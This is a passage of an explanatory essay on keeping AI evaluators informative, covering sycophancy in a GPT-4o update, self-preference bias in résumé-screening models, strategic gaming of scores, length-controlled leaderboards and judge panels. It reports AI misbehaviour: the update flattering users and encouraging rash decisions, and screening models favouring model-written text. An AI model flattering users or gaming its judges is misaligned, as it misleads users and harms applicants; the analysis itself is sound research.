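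The test also recorded people's immediate reactions, and a reply that encourages a rash decision may please a user until the consequences arrive. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. On this point, the update fails the standard that users would endorse the result on reflection. Users were also the people harmed, especially the many who, as OpenAI acknowledges, had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

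OpenAI first changed the system prompt late on the Sunday, which reduced much of the effect, and began restoring the earlier model the next day. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said it would treat behavioural problems as reasons to block a release, even if A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

### Job applications written and screened by models

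Many job applicants now use a language model to write their applications, and some employers use one to screen them. A screening model may favour text that it wrote itself, a tendency known as self-preference.

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) started with 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were in wide use. Several models each wrote a new opening summary for every résumé, leaving the rest unchanged. A model then compared two summaries of the same candidate, one of which it had written, and picked the one it judged stronger.

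Most of the larger models showed a bias of 67% to 82% in favour of their own summaries over the human ones, after controlling for features such as length and tone. The bias is the gap between the two selection rates, so 82% means that a model picked its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one 9% of the time. The models could have preferred their own summaries because they were better written in ways the controls missed, so Xu and colleagues asked 18 people to compare some of the summaries. Three models still tended to choose their own summary when people preferred the human one.

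In a simulated shortlist, a model chose four résumés from ten. There were two for each of five candidates, a human version and a version with the model's own summary. Xu and colleagues report that the versions with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. If this is a ratio, they took about 2.2 to 2.5 of the four places, where an even split would be 2. If it is a gap in percentage points, which is how the paper uses "more likely" elsewhere, they took about 2.6 to 3.5. No employer was involved, and the models date from 2024 or earlier.

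#### Its own text, or any model's?

A model that prefers its own text to a person's isn't necessarily favouring itself, because it might like any text that a model wrote. When Xu and colleagues compared summaries by different models, the results were weaker and mixed. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries by 12% to 15.5% after controls, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's to its own. When human judgements were used to measure quality, none of the three models they tested showed a significant preference for its own text over another model's. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a reanalysis of earlier data on bias between AI systems, also reports no detectable extra preference for a model's own writing. In these comparisons, the harm falls mainly on people who write their own summaries, and less on those who use a different model from the judge.

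Even when every applicant uses a model, the choice of model still has some effect. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had 11 models write cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs. Nine of those models then scored the applications from 1 to 10, based on the CV alone, the letter alone, or both, in 414,000 evaluations.

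When the evaluators saw only the letter, they scored letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash an average of 0.45 points above the norm and letters by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that applicants can run free on a laptop, 0.53 points below it. When they also saw the CV, the most favoured writer's advantage fell to 0.12 points. The largest preference any evaluator showed for its own letters was 0.22 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed essentially none. When the evaluators saw only the CV, they scored well-matched candidates 2.25 points higher than moderately matched ones, about ten times the largest self-preference.

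Small differences can still change who gets an interview when candidates are close. In the worst combination of models, about 1.8 of 25 well-matched candidates lost their place to a weaker candidate because of which model wrote the letters. Pagan and colleagues trace most of the pattern to features such as readability and how closely a letter matches the job advertisement. The evaluators tended to reward the same features, which helps explain why they often agreed. They also consistently gave lower scores to letters from the two models that run on an applicant's own computer. Some of those letters may have been worse, but applicants who can't pay for a better writing tool may still be just as good at the job.

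The two studies measure different things, so their figures don't conflict. Xu and colleagues forced a choice between two summaries with no other information, where even a slight preference can decide nearly every comparison. Pagan and colleagues measured differences in score, and their evaluators had stronger evidence in the CV. For an employer who screens whole applications, the effect is probably closer to the smaller one, at least among applicants who all use a model. But other changes in wording can also affect screening. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) altered résumés without changing the candidates' competence, and AI-polished prose was among the changes that made screening results least stable.

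Employers are also harmed, even if the screening model is unbiased. A carefully tailored letter used to be a sign that the applicant was able and willing to make an effort, but now anyone can produce one in seconds, so letters no longer help employers identify the best candidates. Pagan and colleagues cite an analysis of the job site Freelancer.com by Galdin and Silbert, who estimate that widespread use of AI in written applications leads employers to hire high-ability workers 19% less often.

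## How can evaluators keep their scores informative?

Any score becomes less informative once people can easily produce the features it rewards without the quality that used to come with them. This has happened with tailored cover letters. Evaluators can change what they reward and check their scores against evidence that nobody has optimised.

### When is it worth changing the text?

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, model evaluation as a game with two moves. The evaluator publishes a rule, and then a producer who knows the rule decides whether to change anything. A producer with features x picks the new features x′ that maximise

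score(x′) − c(x, x′)

where c is the cost of moving from x to x′. The evaluator wants to be right about the original x, so it has to choose the rule with the producer's response in mind.

Their example is a school that predicts how well a child will do from the number of books at home. This works until parents learn the rule and buy books that nobody reads. Suppose the school wants children from homes with at least 100 books. In the model, a family scores 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, so a place is worth 2. If each book costs 0.04, a family will buy up to 49 books to get in, but not 50. If the school publishes a minimum of 100, every family that starts with at least 51 books gets in. To admit only those that start with at least 100, the school has to raise the minimum to 149. It then gets the children it wanted, but most of their families have to buy books they don't need.

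Raising the minimum works here because every family pays the same price for books. If some families could buy books at half the price, they would buy up to 99, and no single minimum would separate the families correctly. Producers of text also differ in how much effort they need, since some have better writing tools.

Hardt and colleagues give a fast method for finding a nearly optimal rule when costs take certain forms, and prove that the problem is computationally hard in general. They tested their approach on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, where it classified reviews more accurately than a standard method even when there was little gaming and the estimate of the spammers' costs was wrong.

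### Rewarding real effort

In that model, every change a producer makes is gaming. But a student who adds evidence to an essay to raise its score also improves the essay. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) examine when a scoring rule leads people to put their effort into real improvement.

Suppose an hour of work on a reply adds either 2 points of accuracy or 3 points of presentation. If the score weights accuracy by w and presentation by 1 − w, an hour on accuracy raises the score by 2w and an hour on presentation raises it by 3(1 − w).

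| Weight on accuracy | Gain from an hour on accuracy | Gain from an hour on presentation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

If an hour of work can add either 2 points to accuracy or 3 to presentation, and the evaluator weights accuracy by w and presentation by 1 − w, then working on accuracy raises the score more when 2w > 3(1 − w), which means w > 0.6. An evaluator who cares equally about both features and weights them equally will therefore get only better presentation. The weights have to allow for how easily producers can raise each feature. If a new writing tool doubles what an hour adds to presentation, the threshold rises to 0.75.

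This example assumes that the evaluator can measure accuracy directly. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's main example, a teacher wants students to study but sees only their test and homework scores. An hour of studying adds 2 points to each score. An hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test, and an hour of copying answers adds 3 to the homework, so studying is not the quickest way to raise either score alone. But if the two scores count equally towards the final grade and returns are constant, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the grade, while an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5. Studying is the best choice as long as the test's weight is between one-third and two-thirds.

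If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, a student could replace an hour of studying with 24 minutes of each, get the same scores and have 12 minutes left over. No weights would then make studying the best choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a more complicated formula wouldn't help either, because if any rule that rewards higher feature values can produce the desired effort, a weighted sum can too. When no weights work, the evaluator has to measure something else, such as whether the bank's explanation of a delay matches the courier's record.

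### Controlling for length and style

An evaluator can also estimate how much a feature has contributed to the scores and subtract that amount. AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard on which GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's answers. Its designers didn't correct for length at first, because people in their data also tended to prefer longer answers. Once developers were competing on the leaderboard, it became clear that they could raise their scores by making answers longer in ways that probably wouldn't have worked on people.

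Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, corrected for this with a logistic regression:

P(model beats baseline) = σ(θ + φ × tanh(d/s) + ψγ)

Here θ is the overall gap between the model and the baseline, d is the difference in length between their answers, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict for that model. The last term accounts for the difficulty of the instruction, γ, which may affect one model more than the other. Because tanh levels off, very large differences in length count for little more than large ones.

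After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and averaged the predictions over all the instructions. Suppose a model has θ = −0.2 and φ = 1, and its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Ignoring difficulty, its predicted chance of winning is 64% with the length term and 45% without it, so the model seems better than the baseline but is worse at equal length.

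To test the correction, they asked models to be either concise or as detailed as possible. The table shows the resulting win rates for four of the six models.

| Model | Original, concise | Original, detailed | Corrected, concise | Corrected, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% |
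| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 12.8% | 15.8% | 22.0% |

The correction nearly removed the gap for Mixtral and cut it from 41.4 to 9.7 points for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 2.1, the gap fell only from 15.2 to 12.1 points. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it grew slightly, although it shrank relative to the model's average score. Some of the remaining gap may reflect better answers, since a model asked for detail can add useful information as well as length. The regression can't separate the effects of the two, so it may also lower the scores of answers that are longer because they are more complete.

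The correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. This comparison covered only 38 models and had a p-value of 0.07, so the increase could be due to chance.

None of this shows what would happen if developers optimised for the corrected score. *RM-Bench* (2024) provides some indirect evidence. It tested whether reward models prefer a good concise answer to a worse long one, and language models paired with the reward models that did well were less biased towards length. But optimisation can exploit features that the correction leaves out, which may be why correcting for length didn't prevent overoptimisation in the 2024 experiments on training without a separate reward model.

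#### Current practice on public leaderboards

LMSYS (2024), the group that started Chatbot Arena, added similar controls to its Bradley–Terry model, covering length and the number of headers, bold passages and list items. Arena, as the site is now called, reports that GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini then fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that also controls for how long an answer takes to load.

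The right controls depend on the task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site returned its search leaderboard to the plain Bradley–Terry model in August 2025 because style affects votes differently there. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. These votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the developer whose model wrote the earlier replies, so Arena added a term to the regression for each bias.

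A regression can correct only for features someone thought to include. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues note that recent models seem more emotionally expressive than earlier ones. Counting headers and list items would not capture this change.

### Panels of judges

Combining several judges' scores reduces error if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose each judge's error has a variance of 1, and any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ. The average of k judges then has an error variance of

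ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

If judges are equally noisy and their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.6, averaging three of them reduces the error variance to 0.73 times that of a single judge, and no number of judges can reduce it below 0.6 times. Averaging doesn't remove errors the judges share, such as a preference for long answers.

The gains from panels have been small on difficult comparisons. Feng and colleagues measured how often a verdict changed when they reversed the order of two answers. When one model had written all the answers, a panel of three strong judges was inconsistent on 24.5% of pairs, compared with 25.0% for its best member. A weaker panel was inconsistent on 40.0%, compared with 41.5% for its best member. The gains were larger when the answers came from models of very different ability. On those pairs, the weaker panel was inconsistent on 11.6%, compared with 13.3% for its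 best member.

Having copies of one model debate before giving a verdict made its verdicts less consistent in three of four tests. Having the judge write a rubric once for each question and apply it to every pair of answers worked better, reducing inconsistency by 16.1%. But both results measure only consistency, and a panel whose members all preferred the longer answer would be perfectly consistent.

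Asking one judge several times is simpler, but it only removes random variation. Lail and Markham, who work for the evaluation company Composo AI, found that scoring each answer eight times with GPT-5.4 cost five times as much as scoring it once. Their most accurate setup used a one-sentence criterion and eight scores from a smaller model, and cost 1.3 times as much as a single score from GPT-5.4. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first three scores.

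All of these tests used fixed sets of answers. A panel could fail when text is optimised against it, if the search finds answers that every judge overrates. The panel's scores could also give the search too little guidance. This may have happened in the law-examination study, where tuning for the lowest of several judges' scores produced almost no gain.

### A judge kept out of the optimisation

A team can reserve one judge to assess the results and never use its scores in the search. In the story-writing experiments by Raychev and colleagues, a separate reference judge showed that one writer's stories had got worse during training. This was a favourable case because the reference judge's verdicts defined quality in the experiment. An ordinary held-out judge may share the training judge's errors and miss such a decline.

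Martinez recommends using different model families to write and judge text, and considers the risk of bias greatest when one model rewrites a page, answers the query and scores the answer. He also advises randomising the order of the versions and not telling the judge which one it is scoring. Using different families prevents a judge from favouring its own writing, but the cover-letter study suggests that models from different developers often favour the same kind of writing.

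A held-out judge also becomes less independent each time the team acts on its scores. If the team keeps the version of an instruction that the judge scores highest, the winning score will tend to be too high, as with the selected models on Chatbot Arena. Testing on new prompts would correct the part of the error that comes from chance, but not any part that comes from the judge's preference for long answers. The team can reduce both problems by using one held-out judge to decide when to stop and another, with new prompts, to measure the final result.

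### Checks against known answers

Martinez also recommends keeping at least one measure that needs no judge, such as whether an answer cites a page or whether a reader clicks the link. If the correct answer is known, a program can often check the text directly, as in Kim's experiment with tables.

The bank could collect old cases in which staff established why a card was late, run its agent on them and compare the causes it gives with the records. If the agent invents a cause in 5% of its replies, 60 cases give a 95% chance of catching at least one invented cause. Staff would need to replace the cases regularly, because the team could otherwise tune the agent to them.

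These measures can also reward the wrong thing. In June 2026, Arena launched a leaderboard for AI agents based partly on what happens in users' sessions. At first, its steerability score measured only whether an agent fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so agents that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, and an agent that got everything right the first time earned none. In September, Arena changed the score to assess every turn it could.

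A score for recovering from failed computer commands had the same flaw, because it ignored sessions without failures. Its simple rules for detecting failures also flagged some correct tests and missed some errors. In October, Arena replaced the rules with a language-model judge and began counting failures per command. The new score credits agents that avoid errors, but the judge itself needs checking.

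### Regular samples of human ratings

People can assess qualities that a program can't check. In the 2025 experiment on trained upstream instructions, blind human ratings helped show that the judge's higher scores didn't mean better answers.

Martinez recommends checking each criterion against a human-labelled sample that covers different kinds of cases. The sample has to come from the text that producers are writing now, because optimisation can make a judge less accurate than it was on earlier text. He also advises reporting how many good cases and how many bad cases the judge identifies correctly, because overall agreement can hide its errors. For example, he cites a program that checked whether sources supported the claims in Google's AI Overviews, and agreed with manual checks 95.6% of the time. It classed about 11% of claims as insufficiently supported. If that share is roughly right,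 a program that approved every claim would be correct about 89% of the time while missing every insufficiently supported claim.

Detecting a small difference takes a large sample. Suppose people prefer the old version of the bank's agent 55% of the time. A team would need about 780 blind comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. Annotators in the study by Feng and colleagues took an average of 10.4 minutes to compare two similar answers, so this would take about 136 hours. At that study's labelling rate, it would cost about $3,300. Many companies could afford that a few times a year, but not for every candidate in a search that needs thousands of scores.

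Human ratings also contain errors. Feng and colleagues showed each pair of answers to two annotators in opposite orders. The annotators' verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of pairs when the answers varied widely in quality, and on 33.2% when they were similar. Some of these conflicts reflect real differences in taste. More ratings would reduce the random errors, but not the errors raters make because they lack information such as the courier's record.

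### Secrecy or disclosure?

An evaluator could also hide its criteria. Producers can't easily target a feature they don't know counts, so secrecy can delay gaming. Hardt and colleagues, and Kleinberg and Raghavan, argue that it isn't a robust solution because people can learn the rule from its decisions. For example, if a producer submits two drafts that differ only by 1 point of presentation, and the better-presented one scores 0.3 higher, the producer learns that presentation has a weight of 0.3. Real judges are noisier and consider more features, so learning their preferences takes more submissions, which favours large producers who can make them. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders who already know how the system works.

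Hidden criteria also mislead honest producers. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) studies people who may not fully know the rule or how their efforts affect the features it uses. In the example of accuracy and presentation, suppose the evaluator secretly sets the weight on accuracy at 0.7. A producer who thinks 0.4 and 0.7 are equally likely expects an hour on accuracy to add 1.1 points and an hour on presentation to add 1.35. The producer therefore works on presentation, even though the evaluator chose the weights to reward accuracy.

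Publishing the scoring rule helps if the quickest way to raise the score is also the way the evaluator wants people to improve. If it isn't, publishing the rule speeds up gaming, and keeping it secret only delays gaming until the evaluator finds a better measure. Hardt and colleagues accept that some classifiers may need secrecy to perform well, but note that the law sometimes requires transparency.

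Outsiders can't check a secret rule for errors or unfair effects. Martinez warns, for instance, that a strict filter against promotional text could penalise small publishers who honestly describe their own products. A publisher who doesn't know about the filter can't challenge it.

Arena discloses much of its method but gives some developers more information than others. In February 2026, it released the code that calculates its rankings. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), it also publishes part of its data so that outsiders can audit the leaderboard. However, developers can still test several unreleased versions of a model and privately receive the results, along with data from the conversations. As it promised, Arena now marks the scores of these models as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, but those votes don't remove the advantage of having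 seen the conversations.

An evaluator can publish its criteria and weights but keep its test cases private, as an exam board publishes a syllabus but not the questions. Honest producers then know what to work on, and an independent auditor can inspect the hidden cases confidentially. The evaluator would still need to replace those cases regularly, because every score it returns reveals a little about them.
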